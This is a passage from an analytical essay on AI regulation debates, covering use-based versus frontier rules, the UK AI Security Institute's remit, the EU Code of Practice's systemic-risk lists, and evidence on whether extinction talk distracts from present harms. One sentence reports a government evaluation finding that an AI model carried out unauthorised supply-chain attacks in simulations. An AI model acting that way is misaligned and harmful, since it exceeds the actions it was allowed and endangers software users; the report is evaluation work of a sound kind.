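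Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that use-based rules make later frontier rules easier to pass. They think the hardest part is getting a risk onto the political agenda, and that once a law exists, legislators can amend it instead of starting again. For example, when ChatGPT made general-purpose models a political issue, the EU was already negotiating the AI Act. The bill contained definitions and a system of fines, and the legislators working on it knew the subject. Without it, the Commission would have had to prepare a new proposal first.

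The other benefits they describe depend more on how a law works. They suggest that rules against present harms might require governments to screen models before release, which would help detect dangerous ones. A law that only requires employers to audit hiring software would not lead to such screening. The AI Act's use-based rules provided a legal framework for the new chapter on general-purpose models, but the Act's inspectors were not much help in enforcing it. The Council's presidency concluded that rules for these models needed a more centralised system of enforcement, which led to the AI Office.

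Defenders of use-based rules can also reply that a law may have a limited purpose. A law against discrimination in hiring can work without mentioning weapons. This is a good defence of the American bills that Ball criticised, most of whose titles made their aim clear. It works less well for the AI Act, which AI Now's Amba Kak expected to set the tone for "omnibus regulation of AI". Legislators who believe they have passed a comprehensive law may see less need for another one.

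Even so, rules about everyday uses did not prevent rules for models in Europe, and the chapter's main opponents were not trying to protect job applicants. The fourth step could still hold in a particular legislature, but neither Colorado's law nor the AI Act is an example of it. Without better evidence, the charge is a reason to add rules for models, including models that companies never sell, but not to oppose rules about hiring or credit.

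## The charge that frontier rules miss harms already happening

The present-harms camp, in turn, argues that frontier rules neglect the people AI is already hurting, who often have the least power to fight back. These rules apply to a handful of companies and cover a short list of extreme outcomes, so a company could comply with all of them while the harms continued. Many in the camp suspect that AI companies prefer frontier rules for this reason.

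Hardly anyone in either camp denies that the harms are real. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the report of an inquiry by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It also describes systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, or scan people's faces in public without their consent. The committee found the risks particularly acute for groups already facing disadvantage.

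The experts who led the drafting of Europe's most detailed frontier rules, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, agree that the rules are narrow. In a statement published with the chapter, they said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. The claim that these companies could obey the rules and still leave people unprotected comes mainly from digital rights groups and politicians who negotiated the AI Act. Some campaigners and researchers, including Gebru, support the claim about the companies' motives, but it is the hardest to prove.

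### Bletchley and the meaning of "existential"

The charge reached a wide audience in autumn 2023, when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called it a missed opportunity in an open letter. The signatories included Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and the main trade union federations of Britain and the United States. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length.

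The letter described the summit as "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems, whose makers "now seek to shape the rules". Its examples of present harm were workers fired by an algorithm, loan applicants unfairly profiled by their identity or postcode, and discredited predictive policing. It also implied that attention to remote risks reduces attention to present ones, a causal claim that needs separate evidence.

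The signatories objected to the guest list as well as the agenda, because companies had a great deal of access while unions and community groups had little. Changing the guests would not necessarily have changed the agenda, since trade unionists could also have discussed biological weapons and companies could have discussed bias. The letter did not ask Sunak to ignore future risks. It argued that tackling present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones, but did not explain how.

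Kamala Harris, then US vice president, took up the same theme in London on 1 November. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she acknowledged that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale or make biological weapons that endanger millions, and she called these threats profound. Then she described an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and about the family of a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition.

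Harris used "existential" in a different sense from the extinction statement. The man's loss may threaten everything he has, but not humanity's future. In the personal sense, every fatal road accident is existential too, so calling two risks existential doesn't show that they deserve equal resources. Her examples do show something totals can hide, which is that a harm that looks small beside a pandemic is still serious for the person who suffers it. A government owes that person something even while it prepares for the pandemic.

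Harris raised the point while also supporting frontier rules, and wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". In the same speech, she announced a US institute to test models and said that developers would have to give the government their safety test results. She also announced a reporting programme for unsafe AI in hospitals, and $200 million from ten philanthropies for purposes that included protecting workers and preventing discrimination.

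### How Britain's AI institute dropped bias

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its work would range from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme risk of humanity losing control of AI completely. This stated remit was close to the full spectrum that Harris wanted.

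In February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

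Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. In a statement to Parliament ten days later (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he said that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop remedies for bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy.

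The launch announcement contradicts Kyle on the institute's remit, but the institute's early work partly supports him. In May 2024 the institute (AISI) reported that it had tested leading models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and had checked how well their safeguards worked. Kyle may therefore have dropped work that was mostly still a promise. The promise still mattered, because neither of the alternatives he named, as he described them, involved government scientists testing frontier models for bias.

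Critics objected to the change for different reasons. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of several experts troubled by the turn from safety to national security. AI Now (2025) objected to the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that using frontier models in defence itself creates security threats because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

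In 2026 the institute is one of the best-resourced public bodies of its kind. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Most of its published work this year has dealt with cyberattacks, biological tools and the behaviour of AI agents. In September, for example, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.) According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), in October the institute was evaluating the newest models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

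But the institute has also published work on present harms since 2025, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, fraud, sycophancy, and whether chatbots misinform voters. No title on its blog in that period mentions discrimination. The British government defined the institute's remit by separating security from fairness, not present harms from future ones, so it covers abuse images made from a child's photographs but not software that marks down a job applicant for her ethnicity.

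Britain is nevertheless an imperfect example of the charge, because the institute does not enforce any frontier rules. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on the goodwill of the laboratories. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The government has given its technical expertise mainly to catastrophic risks, but it has not yet passed a comprehensive law on those risks or on present harms.

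### Which risks the EU Code made compulsory

The EU is a better test because its frontier rules are binding. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk leaves room to argue about which risks count. The details are in a code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that 13 independent experts began drafting the code in September 2024, with input from more than 1,000 participants.

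The first draft of the AI Code of Practice named six systemic risks, according to Torchio and Goodger (2025) in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*. The second draft required every signatory to treat five risks as systemic, including large-scale illegal discrimination, according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*. The third draft removed discrimination from the compulsory list.

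| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of human oversight; large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Optional |
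| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four as in the third draft | The developer must consider it, then decide whether it is systemic |

Cyber offence means helping people carry out large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) lists discrimination among the optional risks, alongside risks to privacy, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, environmental damage and threats to democratic processes. Major accidents and failures of critical infrastructure were also optional, so the drafters did not separate mandatory from optional risks by scale alone.

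*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, explains why it mattered whether a risk was on the compulsory list. For each compulsory risk, a developer had to define levels of severity, including one it would treat as unacceptable, and be ready to withhold a model if it could not reduce the risk enough. Outside assessors did not have to look beyond the risks the developer had identified, so if the developer left out discrimination, nobody had to check whether that was a mistake.

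### The protest against the third draft

In late March 2025 the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, joined by the representative of Spain's Council presidency, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the Code. They argued that a systemic risk need not come from a model's most advanced abilities. As Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues summarise the letter, a risk can also be systemic because so many people use the model. Laura Caroli, one of the three who wrote that summary, had helped to draft the Act as a parliamentary adviser.

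A second letter, *Civil society’s urgent warning*, came from groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute, CDT Europe and 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online. Pour Demain, which has called for far more staff to supervise general-purpose models, also signed. The protest therefore had support from people who care a lot about frontier rules and wanted them to cover more.

The letter answered three arguments for the shorter list. One came from the drafters, who had wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories objected that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited made a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. A Code based on the companies' frameworks would also adopt their judgement about which harms matter.

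Another argument was that risks to people's rights arise mainly in the products built on a model, so the companies that build those products should deal with them. The signatories replied that these risks also depend on how developers train and fine-tune the model. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that researchers could find child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a well-known training dataset, only because the dataset was open. Most developers keep their training data private, so an app company that builds on their models can't inspect or clean it.

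This is a strong argument for placing some duties on the developer, and AI Now's allies made the same argument about bias in 2023. It applies less well to problems that arise only when a model is used. If an employer gives a sound model a list of past hires who were nearly all men and asks for more people like them, the model's developer can do little about the result.

The remaining argument for the shorter list was legal, and it depends on what "systemic risk" means.

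### What the final Code requires

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published on 10 July 2025, requires every signatory to identify systemic risks in two ways. The four specified risks from the third draft count as systemic automatically. The developer must also look for others, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In compiling its list, it must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

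The developer then decides which listed risks meet the Act's definition, which requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale. The Code also names possible sources of systemic risk, including "discriminatory bias" and abilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

Suppose the developer from the earlier example, whose frontier model is part of a program that ranks job applications, follows these steps. It has to put discrimination on its initial list. If thousands of employers use products built on the model, the effect on the market may well be significant, and the bias can clearly spread through those products. But the developer may argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because cheaper, older software also marks down women. If that argument is right,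 the developer can remove discrimination from the list and owes no further analysis of it under this chapter.

The developer can't drop biological weapons from the list of risks as it did discrimination. Even if it is convinced that its model gives no useful help with such weapons, it has to work out how such help might lead to an attack, evaluate the model, estimate the risk and decide whether that risk is acceptable. It would have had to take the same steps for discrimination if it had kept that on the list.

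The final text is therefore somewhat better for the present-harms camp than the third draft. Torchio and Goodger welcome what they see as the end of the hierarchy between risks. The hierarchy has ended for any risk a developer has identified as systemic, but the four specified risks still get automatic treatment that discrimination does not. Torchio and Goodger want a future revision to add discrimination to the specified risks. They note that developers must document how they identify risks, which at least gives the AI Office something to challenge.

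Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, had a similarly mixed reaction. According to Andrews, he said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. But he joined other MEPs in complaining about weaker risk assessment and late cuts to public transparency. Axel Voss, another MEP in the group, said they still believed the Code narrowed the law.

### Two readings of systemic risk

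Both readings start from the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The drafters see this requirement as the core of the definition, with reach and harmful effects narrowing the category further. An old problem that becomes more widespread would not qualify unless advanced capabilities contributed to it.

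This reading closely follows the order of the words. It also has a practical purpose, since the drafters feared that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to state that the duties cover only risks specific to frontier capabilities. They also wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, far more than it had even a year later. A small unit would struggle to supervise every risk from every large model.

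Supporters of the broader reading rely mainly on Recital 110, which explains systemic risk in the Act. According to CDT, the recital explicitly mentions harmful bias and discrimination, with risks to individuals, communities or societies. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that legislators took it almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for advanced AI that asks developers to address the same harms. The legislators would hardly have copied those words if they had wanted to exclude discrimination.

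Other parts of the Act support the same reading. Developers have to report breaches of fundamental rights law as serious incidents, and it would be strange to make them report harms they never had to look for. The Commission can consider the number of users when it designates a model. Legislators also added fundamental rights to the definition late in the negotiations.

Even so, the definition still contains the words "specific to". A recital can't override them, and negotiators' later statements about their intentions usually count for less than the text they passed. One way to respect both passages is to read the recital as a list of the kinds of harm that may be systemic, and the definition as the test of whether a particular risk is. The final Code roughly follows this reading, under which a developer can't dismiss discrimination as a category but doesn't have to treat every instance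 as systemic.

Whether discrimination qualifies then depends largely on what "specific" means. If it means that weaker models don't pose the risk at all, discrimination fails the test, but harmful manipulation probably does too, because crude chatbots and fake accounts can also spread lies. The drafters made assessing manipulation compulsory anyway, presumably because more capable models can manipulate people much more effectively. If a risk can qualify because it grows with a model's capabilities, discrimination might qualify too.

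CDT cites research which found that larger language models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even as they became better at understanding the dialect. An employer who used such a model might not notice the prejudice, because it did not take the form of open insults. The finding suggests that greater capability doesn't remove bias and may make some kinds worse. However, the research predates the current generation of models, so a regulator would need new tests before telling today's developers that their models have the same problem.

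The broader reading seems right to require developers to investigate discrimination seriously, but the narrower one also seems right to require some link to advanced capabilities. The Code's weakness is that the developer first decides whether that link exists, and it has a financial interest in finding none. The AI Office could correct this by asking for test results whenever a developer excludes discrimination from its list, which wouldn't require rewriting the Code.

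### Whether companies prefer frontier rules

The drafting of the Code gives some support to the suspicion about companies' motives. Torchio and Goodger cite Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission and to dedicated workshops. The signatories of *Civil society’s urgent warning* feared that the drafters were under pressure to minimise the Code so that more companies would sign. In July, members of the Parliament complained that they had no say over significant changes to the final draft, although most model developers had reportedly received the full text.

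Many companies wanted fewer rules of both kinds, so their access and pressure don't show that they wanted frontier rules in place of rules about bias. A trade association for computer and communications companies called even the final Code too prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. Some firms had repeatedly threatened not to sign it. Microsoft and OpenAI had already resisted duties for general-purpose models in 2022. Meta's Nick Clegg borrowed the present-harms camp's language, and any company that opposes frontier rules can do the same as easily as its rivals can use talk of extinction.

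Yoshua Bengio, who led one of the Code's working groups, had signed the extinction statement, and he edited the International AI Safety Report, which covers bias and privacy as well as more extreme risks. His part in both the Code and the report suggests that the drafters' view of the law, and perhaps their own priorities, helped shape the Code's shorter list, as did lobbying. A more modest version of the charge fits the evidence better: companies would rather have no binding rules, but if they must accept some, they benefit from a short list that resembles what they already do.

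### Whether other laws already protect people

Defenders of frontier rules can reply that the rules don't have to cover discrimination because other laws do. In a passage on the third draft that CDT quotes, the drafters described the optional risks as "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", meaning the rules for high-risk systems and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. Harris had made a related point in London, noting that American privacy and consumer protection laws already applied to AI companies.

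The reply has some force. A law against discrimination in hiring applies whether the employer relies on a frontier model, a spreadsheet or a manager's own judgment. Courts can also compensate victims, and penalties can deter other employers. Compensation would be of little use after an engineered pandemic, which is a good reason for frontier rules to concentrate on irreparable harms.

CDT answers that each of the other laws has gaps. The platform law requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a company that develops a model but runs no such service may not have to do them. The digital markets law covers only designated "gatekeepers" and requires no assessment of fundamental rights. Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide which ones case by case.

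CDT also argues that the AI Act's high-risk rules can fail when a bias comes from the underlying model. The vendor of a high-risk system has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving customers technical information. If a hiring program ranks applicants lower because of their dialect, and the bias lies in a frontier model the vendor can't retrain, the vendor might say it has met its legal duty. A regulator could answer that the choice of model is part of the design and the vendor should have picked a better one. But the vendor can choose sensibly only if it knows about the bias, and the third draft required developers to share little of what they knew about biases in their training data.

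Even laws without such gaps protect people only if someone enforces them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many British laws may already apply to AI, but called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". People often don't know that an AI system has affected them, and nobody may be able to explain why it produced a particular result. Several regulators each deal with part of the problem, and some victims cannot get redress. Developers can also use contracts to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses often have less money and know less about the risks.

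Weak enforcement is a good reason to strengthen the equality and data protection authorities, but a weaker reason to oppose frontier rules. If the AI Office dropped its work on biological weapons, a rejected applicant in Birmingham or Lyon would still have to find out that software had ranked her, obtain evidence of bias, and persuade someone to take her case.

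## Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms

Many in the present-harms camp argue that frontier rules leave people unprotected, and also that talk of catastrophic risk draws attention and action away from present harms. According to this second claim, known as the distraction argument, job applicants and benefit claimants would be better off if politicians heard less about extinction.

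The argument continued after the disputes of 2023. Roytburg and Miller describe it as the belief that a focus on unlikely catastrophes diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that fall mainly on marginalised communities. They consider it one of two main obstacles to collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records a version in which an "elite and theatrical focus" on existential risk draws attention away from more concrete harms.

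### How the distraction is supposed to happen

Most people who make the argument do so in a sentence or two, in an interview or an opinion piece like the 2023 *Nature* editorial. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it in a form that others could test. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

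- it increases hype about AI and investment in it
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation
- AI companies frame public debate around future risks
- political leaders focus their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise.

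Swoboda and colleagues assembled the premises from several critics and do not attribute the whole argument to anyone. One of these critics, the philosopher David Thorstad, had argued in a blog post that companies use talk of existential risk to look safety-minded, and that politicians use it to cover their failure to deal with present problems. A composite like this may leave out the version a particular critic would defend.

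Richards and colleagues, for instance, rely on a simpler mechanism that needs none of the four effects. Governments pass only a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders give money to whatever society treats as a priority. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to settle on a few subjects even if no executive plans a distraction.

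Richards and colleagues conclude that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention and resources from present problems with AI. That is too strong, because the resources could come from elsewhere. They also expect such a campaign to distract people from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration, and whatever it takes from those causes need not come from work on biased software. Still, diversion is plausible in a committee that deals only with AI and has time for one bill.

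### Objections to the four effects

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

Investment did rise, and they cite a finding that funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But they see no evidence that talk of existential risk was the cause, and think it more likely that ChatGPT both attracted investors and made people worry about where the technology was heading. Even if ChatGPT started the boom, though, talk of all-powerful machines could have added to it. Their stronger point is that extra investment need not take away from work on present harms, and could even pay for some of it. Investment might cause more harm by putting unfinished products in front of more people, but that is a different complaint from the one about attention.

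Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside AI executives. They attribute the executives' prominence to their existing power and money, and compare them with tobacco and energy executives, who also dominated policy discussions but usually played down the risks. This comparison explains why AI executives get invited to meetings, but not what makes critics suspicious, which is that they emphasise the worst dangers of their own product when tobacco executives did the opposite.

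Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies consistently steer debate towards the future, but their examples are weak. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. A company that responds to a scandal this way may still prefer to talk to legislators about extinction. In the other example, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. That suggests OpenAI wanted its staff to talk less about risks of any kind, but it does not show what the company emphasised in public.

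More recent events also count against this objection. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI firms put catastrophic risk at the centre of public debate by warning of the dangers of their own products. A better reply, from Swoboda and colleagues, is that frightening people about AI would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since worried voters and politicians would probably want more rules for today's products too.

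California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. These examples refute the crudest form of the distraction argument, that politicians who hear about extinction stop dealing with anything else. They do not show whether Newsom or Biden would have done more about present harms without the talk of catastrophe.

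Both examples are also American. In February 2025, the month after the paper appeared, the British government announced that its AI institute would not focus on bias. Swoboda and colleagues defend the emphasis on existential risk at Britain's 2023 summit by arguing that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, as climate summits discuss warming rather than habitat loss. That argument would not apply to a national institute.

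They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum. A danger as broad as extinction may lead people to consider many ways AI could go wrong, including some already happening. But they accept that some distraction is possible, since a regulator who cares mainly about existential risk may see little point in making developers remove bias and offensive material from training data. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", which leaves open how much distraction there is.

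One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, lists the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, and Uuk co-wrote its position paper on the AI Act. These ties are no reason to dismiss the objections, since readers can check them for themselves. But the paper tends to count missing evidence against the distraction argument, when a lack of evidence leaves the question open.

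### Three experiments on 10,800 people

The most direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results they like. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first study in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second in May, and 4,800 Americans for the third in June. They balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and nobody took part in more than one study.

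In each study, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would see different content in the same style.

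Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call "capability". The researchers realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked separately about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it occurred. Study 3 used all three measures.

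These are the main effects of reading the existential headlines:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
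| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few p-values would normally fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the values upwards.

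The existential headlines alarmed people, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Capability ratings for immediate risks also rose in Study 1, and Study 3 found a smaller rise that could easily have been due to chance. If worry about extinction replaced worry about present harms, the ratings for immediate risks should have fallen.

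Participants in Study 3 also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and that the immediate risks were more likely to happen. Gilardi summarized this in a University of Zurich news release, saying respondents were "much more worried about present risks" than about possible future catastrophes. Yet they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, which is odd if they took the existential risks literally.

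### The fall in Study 2

One result fits the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. This drop was clearly significant before the adjustment. Afterwards the p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off, though 0.049 would have meant almost the same thing. The drop also makes psychological sense, because a biased hiring program may seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction.

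Study 3 used the same question and found a small rise of 0.11. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error running from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. This is evidence against a fall as large as 0.42, at least among Americans. By similar calculations, falls of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale are also unlikely for capability and likelihood.

The two studies' results may have differed by chance or because of differences in design. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, but none in Study 3 were. Each person in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of risk, while people in Study 3 rated all of them. Rating several present harms in a row might remind people how serious these are. Repeating Study 3 with British participants would help separate these explanations.

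The paper's title, that existential risk narratives "do not distract", is a stronger claim than its results support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi conclude only that they found no consistent evidence of a systematic distraction. The finding is still useful, because many people had asserted that alarming stories about AI would make the public care less about bias, and the best available test found no such large effect.

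### Why public worry doesn't settle what legislators do

The experiments tested how reading about extinction affects people's ratings of present harms. The distraction argument is often that stories about extinction displace other stories. An editor who runs a long interview about AI takeover may have no room for an investigation of a benefits system, and readers then never learn about the wrongly accused claimants. Comparing the existential group with the control group, which read nothing, does not capture this loss. A closer test would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about bias instead.

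Rating scales also don't force anyone to choose between risks. A participant can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a committee with time for one more hearing has to pick a topic. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank risks and, in Study 2, to say whether they supported AI policies, but they tested the distraction argument on the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

Even if we could measure public worry perfectly, we might learn little about policy. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI low among important problems, behind unemployment, war, mental health, climate change and others. The researchers argue that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues to which the public gives low priority.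 If so, the attention of ministers, parliamentary staff, regulators and foundations matters most, and none of the three experiments studied these groups.

The British government, for example, dropped bias from its AI institute's remit, and it could do so without the public caring any less about discrimination. If attention to catastrophic risk contributed to that decision, it did so inside the government, and a survey of the public would not detect it.

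Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly read the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, said publicly when the paper appeared that he had been wrong, and that he saw no sign of distraction among the advocacy groups that influence policy either. He thought the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

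The evidence is also getting old. Participants read five headlines in 2024, when such catastrophes seemed remote to most people. They had not spent months hearing company heads call for a pause or a respected researcher warn of a takeover within three years. A more believable threat might distract people more from other concerns, or it might make them more worried about everything AI does.

### Worry and attention in research on climate change

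Psychologists had been studying a similar question about climate change for years. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so concern about one threat falls when concern about another rises. Grist (2010) described California research that found that when a county's unemployment rate rose, fewer residents chose the environment as the most important policy issue. But residents could choose only one issue, so someone who had just lost a job could have switched from the environment to the economy while worrying about the climate as much as before.

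The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people took climate change as seriously as before. The fourth, how serious they thought it was for their own family, fell by only 0.1 points on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

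Attention changed much more than worry. Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million geotagged tweets from the United Kingdom. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic took hold to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about COVID-19 and paid more attention to it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. Sisco and colleagues concluded that attention may be finite, but found little evidence that worry is.

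Not every study agrees. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites work in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts, but describes the evidence as mixed. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) also describes the evidence so far as mixed. The main rival idea is "affect generalization", in which fear of one threat spreads to others, much as the existential headlines in Study 1 raised ratings of immediate risks.

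If AI follows the pattern that Sisco and colleagues found, Hoes and Gilardi's result and the distraction argument could both be right. People might go on worrying about biased software while journalists and politicians discussed it less. Policy could then suffer too. *Unveiling the global nexus*, a study of the pandemic and climate change, cites research finding that COVID-19 delayed climate policies and changed governments' priorities. But the pandemic took up far more of officials' time than any debate about AI has, so any similar effect from talk of extinction would probably be much smaller.

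It also matters whether people see the two problems as connected. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early poster on the same research, drew on 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When COVID-19 received more attention, climate change and terrorism received less, but economic problems and unemployment received more. This is probably because lockdowns put people out of work, so stories about the virus led to stories about the economy.

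Extinction and hiring bias could be connected in a similar way, because both involve AI and often the same companies. A journalist who investigates whether a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities may then ask whether it tests them for bias. But the two subjects may also compete for the only AI story in the evening news or the only AI session at a conference. We can't infer from climate research which effect is stronger.

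### Searches, grants and a student survey

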